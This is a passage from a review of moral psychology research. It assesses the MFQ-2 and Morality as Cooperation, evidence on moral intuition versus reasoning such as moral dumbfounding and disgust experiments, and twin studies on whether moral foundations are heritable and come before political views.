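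In the second study, 3,902 people in 19 other countries, including Japan and Nigeria, answered the 50 questions. The researchers surveyed about 205 people in each country and matched the samples to national populations on characteristics such as age and gender. They then used factor analysis, a method that looks for groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. Each question gets a *loading* on each group, a number that is near 1 if the question belongs to the group and near 0 if it doesn't. The researchers discarded 14 questions that fit more than one group, which left 36, six per foundation.

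Items about equality and proportionality loaded on separate factors. A statement that the world would be better if everyone earned the same loaded .88 on equality and .00 on proportionality, while a statement that hardworking people should end up with more money loaded .72 on proportionality and .02 on equality. Across the 19 countries, the correlation between the two scores averaged only .21, ranging from −.04 in Belgium to .47 in the United Arab Emirates.

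The analysis is weaker evidence that there are exactly six foundations, because Atari and colleagues wrote questions for six foundations and told the program to look for six groups. Their earlier tests of how many groups the data suggested gave answers between five and seven, depending on the settings. Liberty, honour and ownership could not have turned up, because the researchers had written no questions about them.

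The new scores are more consistent than the old ones. Reliability ranged from .73 to .95 across foundations and countries, and averaged between .82 for purity and .90 for care. Five of the six foundations passed the test for comparing averages between countries. Purity failed because 39.5% of one set of item parameters differed between countries, above the accepted limit of 25%. Yet countries seem to differ most on purity, with a correlation of .43 between a country's cultural distance from the United States and its people's purity scores. Some of those differences may come from the wording of the questions.

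Another problem with purity is that the MFQ-2 score mostly measures sexual and religious morality and has little to do with worries that a vaccine will contaminate a baby. The questions with the highest loadings are about chastity (.84) and virginity until marriage (.79). The question about preferring natural medicines to chemically identical artificial ones loads only .25, and the one about treating the body as a temple loads only .21, less than it loads on authority. The purity score also correlates at .72 with religiosity, so a finding that people with high purity scores distrust vaccine experts may only reflect distrust among religious people.

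Splitting fairness into equality and proportionality made the political pattern clearer. With the other scores held equal, people who scored one point higher on equality placed themselves 0.57 points further left on a ten-point scale, while those who scored one point higher on proportionality placed themselves 0.30 points further right. Higher care scores also went with a position further left (0.25), and higher loyalty (0.24), authority (0.55) and purity (0.13) scores with one further right. The old fairness score averaged equality and proportionality, so it must have partly hidden their opposite links to politics.

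The familiar division into individualizing and binding foundations was clear in American data, where proportionality joined the binding group. Among the 19 countries of the second study, only Ireland and New Zealand showed something similar. In Peru, the foundations formed two clusters that were divided differently, and in the other 16 countries they formed just one. Contrasting "individualizing" and "binding" people may therefore explain trust mainly in the United States and a few similar countries.

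The third study tested whether the new scores predict results on other scales. Its 1,410 participants, 82% of them American and the rest Indian or Canadian, filled in both questionnaires and a selection of 18 other scales. The researchers registered 18 predictions in advance, and the data supported 17. For instance, people with high care scores showed more empathy, and people with high equality scores were more supportive of redistribution. Across 30 outcomes, the MFQ-2 explained an average of 37% of the differences between people, compared with 30% for the original.

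That gain is real but somewhat inflated, because the developers chose the outcomes to match their six foundations. Some of the other correlations are odd. Equality correlated at .42 with a preference for rewarding merit, almost as strongly as proportionality did (.50), and purity correlated at .43 with psychopathic traits. One possible explanation is that some participants agree with statements regardless of their content. Agreeing with any of the 36 final statements raises the score, so the questionnaire cannot easily separate these participants from people with strong moral views. Zakharin and Bates needed a separate factor for this habit in their analysis of the old MFQ.

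Zakharin and Bates tested the MFQ-2 in 2023 and reported that its six-part structure replicated. *Separate and unequal*, a January 2026 paper on how moral behaviour affects people's judgements of each other, presents the six foundations as the theory's current version.

### Honour and ownership

The case for honour comes from Iran, where Atari, Graham and Morteza Dehghani ran six studies with 1,945 participants, published in 2020. They first checked whether the old questionnaire worked there, and they also interviewed Iranians about what they considered moral. People described *qeirat*, a set of values about guarding and protecting female relatives, romantic partners, the wider family and the country. A man with qeirat is expected to defend his family's reputation, with violence if necessary. The researchers concluded that qeirat was a foundation in Iran in addition to the existing five.

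Asking people what they value is a good way to find concerns that an American list would miss. But evidence from one country cannot show that honour is a foundation everywhere, and qeirat may be a local mixture of loyalty, family feeling and rules about sex. Many societies have honour codes, so the idea is worth testing in more of them.

Atari and Haidt argued in a 2023 commentary that ownership may meet all five of the theory's criteria for a foundation. People judge quickly who owns what, every known society has some notion of ownership, and many animals defer to whichever animal reached a place first. Respecting possession is also stable in evolutionary models, meaning that once most animals do it, none gains by doing otherwise. This is a good argument about origins, but without a questionnaire to measure concern for ownership, nobody can say whether people who care more about it differ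 in whom they trust.

### Morality as Cooperation

Curry's list also includes property, but he derived it from a general principle. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) argues that morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to problems of cooperation. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others do, separates games in which one side's gain is the other's loss from games in which both can win. The second kind includes several distinct problems, and Curry's theory, Morality as Cooperation, matches a moral value to the solution of each one.

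| Moral value | Problem | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Deciding how to share resources among relatives | Help kin when the benefit to shared genes outweighs the cost |
| Group loyalty | Everyone gains by acting together, but nobody is sure what the others will do | Conventions, leaders, badges of membership |
| Reciprocity | Each side is tempted to take a benefit and give nothing back | Cooperate with people who cooperate, and punish cheats |
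| Bravery | A fight over food, territory or mates could injure both sides | Display strength, so that the weaker side can back down |
| Respect | The same fight, for the weaker side | Defer to the stronger side |
| Fairness | Two sides want the same divisible thing | Split it by bargaining power, which means equally if they are equally strong |
| Property | Two sides want something that one already holds | Leave it with the holder |

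The theory predicts that people everywhere will regard all seven kinds of behaviour as good. To test this, Curry and colleagues collected 3,460 paragraphs about morality from an archive of ethnographies, the accounts anthropologists write after living in a society. The paragraphs covered 60 societies chosen to represent the world's regions. Two of the researchers read each paragraph and decided whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third person, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs they had found relevant.

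This produced 962 observations, and in 961 of them the cooperative behaviour was considered good. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who could admire someone for stealing openly because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid. Seven other passages about the Chuuk described respect for property as good.

The result is impressive, but a very different one was unlikely. Few ethnographers describe people who think it wrong to help their family, and the coders counted a bare mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. The average society had evidence for 4.4 of the seven values. Agreement between the two sets of coders was only moderate at first, and it was poor for fairness because the third coder counted sharing in general as fairness. The coders settled these differences by discussion. More importantly, they did not look for approval of purity or of compassion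 towards strangers. The study therefore supports the claim that cooperation is considered moral everywhere, but leaves open whether other things are too.

*Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) expanded the sample to 256 societies and used a text dictionary, a list of words for each moral value that a program counts in a text. The researchers checked the program's results against the earlier hand-coding and again found most of the seven values in most societies, in every region, with minor variations by region and by how people got their food. In *The Extended Morality as Cooperation Dictionary (eMACD)*, Malik, Youk and colleagues (2025) then built a dictionary from crowd-sourced annotations, as the developers of the extended Moral Foundations Dictionary had done for the foundations.

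Text dictionaries make it easy to analyze enormous amounts of writing, but they detect only the concerns their makers included. Researchers can find cooperation in a sermon using a dictionary of cooperation words, and purity in the same sermon using a dictionary of purity words. Comparing the two dictionaries requires an outside test, such as which one better predicts how readers react.

#### Curry's objection and the reply

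Curry's main objection in *What's Wrong with Moral Foundations Theory*, published in Behavioral Scientist, is that the foundations do not come from any theory. Haidt and his colleagues drew up their list from what others had written, so they have no principled way to tell what is missing or what doesn't belong. Curry thinks the list leaves out four of the best-established kinds of cooperation: helping kin, returning favours, costly displays such as bravery, and respecting possession. He considers care too general to be a foundation, because caring for a daughter and caring for a stranger have different causes. He also thinks purity doesn't belong, because avoiding disease, like avoiding predators, is not a problem of cooperation.

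The criticism about family still applies to the new questionnaire. The first pool of MFQ-2 statements included several about loyalty to one's family, but the loyalty items in the final version concern countries, communities and sports teams. Family appears only in an authority item about obeying parents.

Defenders of the foundations accept that the first list was arbitrary and never meant to be complete, and they have invited others to add to it or cut it. But they defend starting from observation, because a theory that starts from a principle leaves out whatever doesn't fit it. People moralise food, sex and the treatment of corpses, and a theorist who begins with cooperation has to explain these rules away or ignore them. The review *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* similarly criticises Curry's theory for neglecting the role of disgust.

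This seems a fair answer on purity. In the MFQ-2 data, the purity questions formed their own group, contrary to what Morality as Cooperation predicts. Curry could reply that these questions are mostly about chastity and so are really about mating and family, which are cooperative matters, and the data can't rule that out.

Game theory doesn't clearly support Curry, either. *The Evolutionary Stability of Moral Foundations* models each of the five original foundations as a change to the payoffs in a simple two-player game. The five are distinguishable and evolutionarily stable, so they can have a mathematical basis after all. But some subsets of the five are enough to describe every stable preference.

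The larger difficulty for a theory of trust is that Curry's best evidence concerns values people share. If everyone in 60 societies approves of bravery and returning favours, those values cannot explain why one parent believes the CDC and another doesn't, unless some people hold them more strongly than others. Curry et al. (2019) developed a questionnaire that measures these differences, with a separate score for each of the seven values, which makes it more relevant for testing the extended theory.

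### The lists side by side

The 2012 column follows *The Righteous Mind*, in which Haidt moved concerns about equality from fairness to liberty.

| Concern | 2004 | 2012 | 2023 | Morality as Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering | Yes | Care | Care | Not separate |
| Equal shares | Under reciprocity | Under liberty | Equality | Fairness |
| Reward for contribution | Under reciprocity | Fairness | Proportionality | Fairness |
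| Returning favours | Reciprocity | Under fairness | Not measured | Reciprocity |
| Group loyalty | Candidate | Loyalty | Loyalty | Group loyalty |
| Rank and deference | Hierarchy | Authority | Authority | Respect |
| Purity | Yes | Sanctity | Purity | No |
| Freedom from domination | No | Liberty | Candidate | No |
| Family | No | No | No | Family |
| Bravery | No | No | No | Bravery |
| Ownership | No | No | Candidate | Property |
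| Honour | No | No | Candidate | Not separate |

Schwabe's extended version does not fit in a single column. The abstracts of the two papers identify the theories behind the model but don't list individual foundations. Schwabe takes cultural values from the extended foundations and evolved ones from Morality as Cooperation, so the combined model includes both the foundations and Curry's seven values, and loyalty, fairness and deference appear twice. The model also sets aside Curry's view that care and purity are not distinct moral domains.

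The split between equality and proportionality has the best support of the proposed additions. The evidence comes from large samples in many countries, and in most of them the two scores are nearly independent. The scores are also associated with opposite political leanings. Ownership has the next-best evidence of universality, because the ethnographic record for property is strong, but there is much less evidence on how people differ on it. Liberty separates libertarians from everyone else in a very large sample, but the evidence that it is a distinct and universal foundation is thin. Honour has been studied properly as a foundation only in Iran. Equality, proportionality and liberty look the most useful for explaining who trusts whom, since people demonstrably differ on them.

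## Whether moral intuition comes before reasoning

A concern for equality or liberty can steer trust in the way Schwabe describes only if it acts before a person reasons about whom to believe. Before the list of foundations existed, Haidt (2001) argued in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* that moral judgements come from quick intuitions, and that people mostly put together their reasons afterwards. He called this the social intuitionist model.

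Haidt claimed that moral intuition comes before reasoning and that it usually determines the verdict. These are separate claims, because an intuition could come first and still make no difference if reasoning then settles the matter. The evidence that intuition comes first is much stronger than the evidence that it determines the verdict.

### Haidt's model, link by link

Haidt drew his model as two people joined by arrows, which he called links. Suppose Anna hears that her neighbour Robert has been reading his teenage daughter's diary.

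Anna feels at once that this was wrong, without any sense of having worked it out. Haidt calls this the *intuitive judgement* link. If someone asks her why it was wrong, she looks for arguments that support the verdict she already has (*post hoc reasoning*). She then tries those arguments on her friend Ben (*reasoned persuasion*). Haidt suspected that when such arguments succeed, it is less because of their logic than because they trigger a new intuition in the listener. Anna's might remind Ben how he felt when his mother opened his letters. Ben may also come to disapprove of Robert because Anna does, without hearing any argument (*social persuasion*).

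Haidt added two links that he thought people use much less often. In *reasoned judgement*, a person follows an argument to a conclusion that overrides the intuition. He expected this mainly when the intuition is weak and the person has attention to spare, and he thought the old feeling often remains after the opinion changes. In *private reflection*, a person thinking alone calls up a competing intuition, usually by imagining someone else's position. If Anna pictures Robert terrified that his daughter is suicidal, she may feel differently about the diary. She can then go with the stronger feeling or apply a rule to choose between them.

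In the model, people therefore change their moral judgments mainly through other people. Anna will rarely question her own verdict, but Ben might question it. Haidt compared a person giving moral reasons to a lawyer building a case, whereas Kohlberg had imagined someone closer to a judge. Haidt also thought Kohlberg's interviews exaggerated the role of reasoning, because a stranger who challenges every answer makes people reason far more than they normally would. He expected little from arguments between people who start with strong opposing intuitions, since they may end up further apart.

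Haidt claimed only that reasoning is "rarely the direct cause" of moral judgement. He offered his model only as a plausible alternative to Kohlberg's view, because much of his evidence came from research on other kinds of judgement. For example, people who watch five seconds of someone's behaviour form almost the same impression as people who watch for much longer. That is good evidence about first impressions, but it doesn't establish that moral judgements work the same way.

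### How fast a moral reaction is

In a more direct test, Van Berkum, Holleman and colleagues (2009), in *Right or Wrong?*, recorded the electrical brain activity of people in the Netherlands as they filled in a survey on topics such as euthanasia, abortion and soft drugs. One group was 21 members of a strict Christian party, and the other was 22 non-religious men who voted for parties with opposing programmes. All the participants were men because the Christian party did not admit women at the time. Each statement appeared one word at a time, and a single word determined its position, as in "I think euthanasia is an acceptable/unacceptable course of action".

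The brain's response to that word differed within 200 to 250 milliseconds, depending on whether the word clashed with the reader's values. A second difference appeared at around 400 milliseconds, in a signal that usually reflects how hard a word is to fit into its context. A third appeared between 500 and 650 milliseconds, which the researchers interpreted as extra attention to something unpleasant. Both groups showed the same pattern, but for opposite statements. When the researchers moved the word to the start of the sentence, so that readers saw "acceptable" before they knew what the statement was about, the differences vanished, so the words alone can't explain them.

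These readers reacted before they reached the end of the sentence, which left no time to weigh arguments about it. But the differences were small, around half a microvolt. The researchers had not predicted the earliest one and could only speculate about what it meant. They had also asked the readers for their opinions, so they couldn't tell whether people react the same way when reading a newspaper.

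The larger difficulty is that these men had presumably made up their minds about euthanasia years earlier. Most people know that seven times eight is 56 without working it out, although they once learned it slowly. Similarly, a man who spent months thinking about euthanasia when his father was dying might react to the survey as quickly as one who had never thought about it. The effects also shrank by roughly a third when the researchers included answers that were only mildly for or against, which fits the idea that a fast reaction partly reflects an existing opinion. So the speed of these reactions shows that people need no fresh reasoning to reach a verdict, but not whether earlier reasoning helped to form it.

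People can also judge scenes they have never seen before. Julian De Freitas and Alon Hafri reported in 2024 that people reliably picked out moral transgressions in pictures shown for less than a tenth of a second. They couldn't have been recalling stored opinions about pictures that were new to them, so this is better evidence that new moral judgements can be fast. Fast judgement probably works best for acts that are visibly wrong, like one person hitting another. People can't recognize a vaccine mandate or a carbon tax by sight, so someone has to explain it first.

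### Julie and Mark

The best-known evidence that intuition decides moral judgments comes from people's responses to a story Haidt wrote about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who decide to have sex once. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Haidt designed the story so that the usual objections would fail. Most people still said at once that it was wrong, and then looked for reasons. They mentioned birth defects until they remembered the contraception, and emotional damage until they remembered that the siblings felt closer. Many ended up saying that they couldn't explain why but just knew it was wrong, a state Haidt called *moral dumbfounding*.

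Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy never published the study behind the story in a journal. In 2000 they interviewed about thirty students at the University of Virginia. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* reports that the students heard three stories: Julie and Mark, a case of cannibalism, and Kohlberg's dilemma about Heinz and the drug, which the researchers expected people to reason about calmly. The students were also invited to drink juice into which the experimenter had dipped a sterilised cockroach, and to sign away their souls after death. An interviewer argued against whatever they said. Stanley (2019) reports that 20% accepted Julie and Mark's actions at the start of the interview and 32% at the end, so most kept a verdict they could not defend to the interviewer's satisfaction.

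Haidt argues that if people's verdict depended on their reasons, refuting those reasons should change it. A follow-up experiment seems to support him. *Moral Dumbfounding*, a page of lecture notes, quotes a 2008 chapter in which Haidt and Björklund report giving half of their participants a distracting task during the interview. The distraction made people more dumbfounded but did not change their verdicts. This is what we would expect if finding reasons takes conscious effort and condemning the siblings doesn't. But the 2000 manuscript does not include this experiment, and a brief report is weak evidence for a large claim.

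#### Did people really have no reasons?

The inference works only if the participants accepted that nothing bad would come of the siblings' night together. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, asked 24 students to rate, from 0 to 100, how believable each part of the story was. The students readily believed that Julie and Mark would keep the secret (83), but not that the relationship would be unharmed (25) or that there would be no bad consequences for anyone (20).

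Next, Royzman and colleagues ran the interview themselves with 28 students, and 21 condemned the siblings. The interviewer insisted that "no harm has occurred or will occur", and nobody changed their verdict. The average number of reasons people gave fell from about two to 0.3, and 15 of the 21 agreed at some point that they had no strong reason but felt the act was wrong, as dumbfounded people would. But all 21 then said they still did not believe the story was free of bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of them, they all admitted they had dropped their reasons without good cause. Most said they had felt pressured to, or thought they had to answer as if no harm were possible.

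Some of the reasons the students dropped were good ones. People who condemn a drunk driver don't change their minds when they learn that he got home safely, because he could have killed someone. Likewise, learning that the siblings weren't hurt gave students no reason to change their minds if they had said that the act could have hurt the siblings, or thought that incest is wrong whether or not it hurts anybody. Consistent with this, Stanley found that drawing people's attention to harm that could have happened made their judgements harsher.

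In their last study, Royzman and colleagues surveyed 53 students over several weeks. They looked for people who believed the story was harmless and thought breaking a moral rule is fine if nobody gets hurt, but still condemned Julie and Mark. Four students met this description. In follow-up interviews, one changed her verdict, another changed her principle, and a third explained that he had only been reporting what society thinks, which left one student who was dumbfounded.

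#### The retests

Cillian McHugh and his colleagues at the University of Limerick have run most of the studies since. In *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2017), participants in a repeat of the interview admitted having no reason in 17% of responses. The rates were 20% and 16% on a computer version with no interviewer, so politeness to an interviewer can't be the whole explanation.

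They also thought that Royzman's team had been too quick to conclude that people had reasons for their judgments. For example, Pat might turn down a swim because getting changed and dried is too much effort. If his friend John adds that the beach will be packed because of a surfing competition, Pat might say "Yeah exactly!", even though that isn't why he said no. In the same way, a student's agreement that incest might damage a relationship doesn't show that this thought led to the student's judgment.

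McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or rationalizations*, tested this in three studies, the largest with 502 people online. Participants judged Julie and Mark, wrote down their reasons, read counterarguments, and then chose between saying that there was nothing wrong, that it was wrong and they could give a valid reason, or that it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. The researchers also offered them two ready-made reasons, one about harm and one about breaking moral norms. The result depends on whom one leaves out of the count:

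| People left out | People remaining | Couldn't think of a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 502 | 88 (18%) |
| Anyone who agreed with either ready-made reason (Royzman's rule) | 84 | 9 (11%) |
| Only those who agreed with a reason and had also written it down unprompted | 294 | 52 (18%) |
| The same, except that a harm reason counts only if the person also condemns other risky activities | 345 | 69 (20%) |

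Royzman's rule is flawed because, of the 125 participants who said that Julie and Mark had done nothing wrong, 66 had agreed with at least one of the ready-made reasons for condemning them. If half of the people who approve also accept a reason to condemn, accepting one can't explain much of the disapproval. The rule in the last row isn't very convincing either. It counts people as inconsistent if they object to the risk of harm in incest but don't object to boxing or rugby, and many sensible people hold both views.

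The two teams disagree less than it seems. Under Royzman's rule, nine people in McHugh's whole sample of 502 (1.8%) were dumbfounded, as was one student in Royzman's sample of 53 (1.9%). The teams disagree about how to count people who had reasons available but may not have used them. Even by McHugh's highest count, about four in five people were not dumbfounded, and giving a reason was the most common response.

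Dumbfounding also occurs outside Western student samples and in response to dilemmas that don't involve taboos. In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave four stories each to 42 Chinese students, 181 Indians and 253 people mostly from the Middle East and North Africa. In both the Chinese and Indian samples, about half of the participants admitted at least once that they had no reason for their judgment. The Indians did so more often about the trolley dilemma, in which killing one person saves five (26%), than about the incest story of Julie and Mark (18%). This doesn't fit well with Haidt's original contrast between dilemmas that people reason about and taboos that they merely feel are wrong.

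One explanation is that people mostly learn what is wrong by seeing others treat it as wrong. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* suggests that because people don't discuss taboo acts, they get a lot of practice condemning them and none explaining why. For example, a Scottish parliamentary committee once took less than a minute to reject a petition to legalise incest between consenting adults. People's ability to give reasons also depends on the question. Uhlmann and Zhu found that people who couldn't justify condemning a harmless but offensive act could much more often justify their opinion of the person who did it. Perhaps their reason all along was that only a strange sort of person would do that.

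A native English speaker can hear that "the red big car" is wrong without being able to state the rule about adjective order that explains the reaction. Similarly, when people can't explain a moral judgement, this shows that they lack access to whatever produced it, but it doesn't show that a feeling alone produced it.

Neither team has settled whether the moral judgement or the belief in harm came first. Royzman and colleagues concede that many of their students may have concluded that the siblings would suffer because they already thought the act was wrong. If so, the students had sincere reasons, but formed them after the judgement. That would be close to what Haidt claimed, and it would also mean that a moral judgement had changed what people believed about the facts.

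### Disgust experiments

A more direct way to test whether feelings cause moral verdicts is to change the feeling and see whether the verdict changes. Psychologists have tried this many times with disgust, by seating people near a foul smell or giving them something nasty to drink and then asking how wrong various acts are. Since the smell or drink has nothing to do with the acts, any extra harshness must come from the feeling.

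In a meta-analysis of 50 studies, Landy and Goodwin found that the effect of disgust on moral judgment nearly disappears after correcting for unpublished null results. The effect seemed stronger when the disgust came from taste or smell than from other senses, so taste was worth testing properly.

Kendall Eskine and colleagues published the best-known taste experiment in 2011, with only 57 participants. People who drank a bitter drink judged moral offences more harshly than people who drank water or something sweet, and the effect seemed to come from the 19 conservatives. Eric Ghelfi and colleagues published a replication in 2020, with 1,137 people in 11 studies. The effects were smaller than in the original for the whole sample and for liberals and conservatives separately. Some were in the opposite direction, and none was distinguishable from zero.

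Responses to the story of the siblings Julie and Mark give the same impression. Haidt had reported that people's feelings about offensive but harmless acts predicted their verdicts better than their beliefs about harm did. Royzman found the opposite among 53 students. Disgust at the story was correlated with condemnation, but no longer predicted it once the researchers accounted for whether a student believed the siblings' relationship would survive.

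These results weaken the version of intuitionism in which a moral verdict is little more than a gut feeling mistaken for a judgement. They count less against Haidt's own model, because he defined intuition as a kind of thinking and said that his contrast between intuition and reasoning was not one between emotion and thought. A person could also feel disgust at an act because she has already quickly judged it to be wrong. But these experiments give little support to the idea that a parent's squeamishness about needles will turn by itself into a moral objection to vaccines.

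### Are reasoned answers slower?

The psychologist Joshua Greene gave reasoning a larger part than Haidt did, drawing mainly on evidence from trolley dilemmas. Most people think it acceptable to divert a runaway trolley from a track where it will kill five people onto one where it will kill one. Most also think it wrong to save the five by pushing a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. On Greene's *dual-process* account, the thought of pushing someone sets off a quick emotional objection, and people who approve of the push have overridden it with slower, deliberate reasoning. Philosophers call judging the push wrong *deontological*, since it rests on duties and rights, and approving of it *utilitarian*, since it aims at the best total outcome.

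In 2008 Greene and colleagues had people judge such dilemmas while doing a distracting task. The distraction slowed their utilitarian judgements but not their other judgements, which suggested that utilitarian judgements use conscious attention. Other researchers found that patients with damage to a part of the frontal lobe important for emotion were unusually willing to approve of harms like the push.

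If Greene were right, everyone would start with an intuition, but reasoning would regularly change the answer. In *The intuitive greater good* (2019), Bence Bago and Wim De Neys tested this by asking participants for two answers to the same dilemma. Participants first gave whatever answer came to mind, under conditions meant to make deliberation nearly impossible, such as a tight deadline. Then they saw the dilemma again and could take as long as they liked. Across four studies, most people whose final answer was utilitarian had already given that answer the first time, so they had reached it by intuition rather than by correcting an intuition.

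This counts against the idea that good moral answers come from slow thinking. In *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy* (2020), De Neys objects to the assumption that deliberate thinking is correct by definition. *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) extends the criticism to theories of fast and slow thinking in general. Greene replied in *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023). He accepts that trolley dilemmas do not set a fast process against a slow one, but he still thinks they set an emotional process against a rational one, mainly because of the evidence from patients with brain damage. He writes that his theory "needs revision".

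Other evidence is mixed. Bertram Gawronski and colleagues reported in 2017 that distraction makes people more reluctant to act at all, which would explain results like Greene's without any special link between reasoning and the greater good. The lecture notes *Conflicting Evidence against a Dual-Process Theory of Moral Judgement* point out that this finding and Bago and De Neys's both count against the dual-process theory but seem to conflict with each other. Joseph Paxton, Lyle Ungar and Greene found in 2012 that people gave more utilitarian answers after solving puzzles whose intuitive answers are wrong. *Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene (2012, Cognitive Science)* lists one later attempt that failed and one that succeeded, which Paxton's own group ran with a different dilemma.

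Bago and De Neys's result gives intuition a larger role than Greene thought. But if people can have intuitions favoring both answers at once, the claim that intuition comes first doesn't predict which answer they will give. For example, a parent may feel that it is wrong to inject a healthy baby and also that it is wrong to leave the baby unprotected.

### When arguments work

Few people change their minds about Julie and Mark. In McHugh's largest study, 27 of the 379 participants who condemned the siblings at the start (7%) were neutral or approving by the end. But the counterarguments mostly repeated that nobody got hurt, which many participants didn't believe.

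Paxton, Ungar and Greene compared a strong argument with a weak one in the same 2012 paper. Some participants read that disgust at incest evolved to prevent birth defects, so it is no guide to a case where the siblings used contraception. Others read that the siblings' lovemaking put more love into the world. The strong argument persuaded more participants than the weak one when they had to wait two minutes before answering. Haidt's model allows for reasoning to change a moral judgment in this way, but he expected it to be rare.

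Arguments can also influence people outside the laboratory. In an experiment published in 2020, Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer had 1,332 philosophy students study and discuss the ethics of either eating factory-farmed meat or charitable giving. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group thought eating such meat was unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. Dining-card records showed that meat fell from 52% to 45% of the meat group's purchases and stayed at 52% for the charity group. The result also fits Haidt's model, in which people change their minds mostly through the influence of others, because the students discussed the topic with each other. The experiment can't separate the effect of the argument from the influence of classmates.

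Reasoning may matter most long before the moment of judgement. Fine's *Is the Emotional Dog Wagging Its Rational Tail, or Chasing It?* argues that automatic judgements can come from earlier reasoning that has become habit. A student who gives up meat after a philosophy class may, ten years later, feel revulsion at a steak before she thinks about farming. An experimenter who timed her reaction would correctly call it an intuition. Haidt's model covers the period from an event to the conversation that follows, so it is easy to overlook how the intuition formed.

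### The version that survives

There is good evidence for a modest version of the claim that intuition comes first. People usually reach a moral verdict before they have consciously reasoned about the case, they seldom change it in a single sitting, and some cannot explain it. The stronger claim, that the verdict is only a feeling and the reasons play no part in it, does not hold up. Disgust from an unrelated source doesn't change verdicts, most people who condemn the incest in the Julie and Mark story have reasons they believe, and a good argument can change their minds if they have time to think about it.

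Schwabe's phrase about intuitions that "anchor reasoning" requires only the modest version of the claim, if "anchor" means a starting point that people can leave. Even so, these experiments don't test the extended theory directly. None of them measured how strongly participants endorsed each foundation, so they can't show that people with high purity scores, for example, have different first reactions from everyone else. They also examined moral verdicts but not beliefs about facts or experts.

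## Whether moral foundations come before political views

Extended Moral Foundations Theory treats moral concerns as a source of trust, but a person's political party could shape both. Suppose a woman named Carol has voted Republican since her twenties, mainly because her family did. When politicians she likes begin attacking the CDC, she stops trusting it. She has also spent years hearing those politicians praise tradition and patriotism, and she scores high on the binding foundations when a researcher gives her the MFQ. In the researcher's data, Carol looks just like someone whose respect for tradition led her to distrust the agency.

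If most people are like Carol, foundation scores can't be the source of their trust in authorities. Researchers have mostly studied whether foundations come before political views in general, but their results matter here too because party loyalty is the main rival explanation for trust.

### What the theory predicts

In 2017 the political scientists Kevin Smith, Peter Hatemi and their colleagues argued that if political views grow out of innate moral intuitions, a person's foundation scores should be fairly stable over time. When the scores do change, the person's politics should change afterwards in a predictable direction. The scores should also be partly heritable, meaning that genes should account for some of the differences between people.

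Haidt reviewed an earlier draft for another journal in 2014 and later put his review online. In the review, *Are moral foundations heritable?*, he accepts the three predictions with some qualifications. The main one is that political ideology is "socially sticky", so a small change in someone's moral outlook needn't alter how they describe their politics. A man who becomes more compassionate after travelling in a poor country may still call himself a conservative.

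Moral concerns could plausibly shift without changing people's politics, but that makes the theory harder to test, because a study that finds no political change is then only weak evidence against it. Haidt thought big shifts in moral concerns might show up in later ideology, but he didn't say how big they would have to be.

A trait can be innate without being very heritable. Genes give people two legs, but most differences in the number of legs come from accidents, so the number of legs is barely heritable. Similarly, all humans could share an innate sense of loyalty even if genes had nothing to do with why some people score higher on it than others. Low heritability would therefore count much more against the idea that people are born with moral leanings that pull them left or right than against the claim that the moral mind has an innate first draft.

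### The Australian twins

Smith, Hatemi and colleagues tested the predictions on a panel of Australian twins and their families, surveyed around 2008 and again around 2010. People's foundation scores changed substantially between the surveys, and these changes explained little of the change in their political attitudes. The researchers also found little evidence that the scores were heritable.

Twin studies estimate heritability by comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of their genetic variation. The usual formula doubles the gap between the two groups' correlations. If loyalty scores correlated at .50 between identical twins and at .35 between fraternal twins, the heritability of loyalty would be 2 × (.50 − .35), or 30%. The formula assumes that both kinds of twins share their surroundings equally, so the estimate is too high if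 parents and friends treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins. The essay *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* describes a decades-old dispute over such estimates, particularly for traits in which the effects of genes and culture are hard to separate.

#### Haidt's objection

Haidt thought that the design suited the question but that the researchers had barely measured the foundations. The first survey used ten items for the foundations, two for each, and 23 for ideology. Haidt's group had left three of the ten out of the MFQ because they didn't make it more reliable. The second survey used the official 20-item version of the MFQ.

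To see how much this mattered, Haidt took the answers of 28,596 people who had completed the original 40-item questionnaire and scored them with each set of items:

| Version | Items per foundation | Average internal consistency | Average strength of correlation with ideology |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFQ, 30 items | 6 | .74 | .45 |
| MFQ, 20 items | 4 | .71 | .40 |
| First twin survey, 10 items | 2 | .53 | .29 |

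Noisy scores make a stable trait look unstable. If two surveys measure a trait with reliabilities of .53 and .71, the expected correlation between them is at most the square root of .53 × .71, or about .61, even if nobody's moral concerns have changed. Haidt compared this problem to using two drawings by his eight-year-old son, made two years apart, to judge whether a mountain had changed, while using photographs to judge a second mountain.

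Smith and colleagues checked their short scales against the 20-item version and found correlations of .73 to .88. Haidt replied that the longer scales included the short scales' items, so some correlation was inevitable. To illustrate, he generated four columns of random digits and found that the average of the first two correlated at .74 with the average of all four.

Haidt concluded that the twin data support few conclusions about heritability and none about stability. He seems right about stability for this panel, given how weak the first survey was. But a poor test leaves the theory's predictions untested. Haidt's remaining argument was that moral outlook is probably somewhat heritable because nearly every aspect of personality is.

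#### Later estimates of heritability

Smith and Hatemi (2020), in *Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?*, revisited the question by deliberately analysing Moral Foundations Questionnaire data in ways that would make the foundations look heritable. For instance, they dropped items on which fraternal twins resembled each other at least as much as identical twins did. Their heritability estimates were still only 12–14% for the ten-item version and 23–24% for the 20-item one, and models with no genetic influence fitted equally well. The higher estimates from the longer questionnaire would be expected if noise were hiding some of the heritability.

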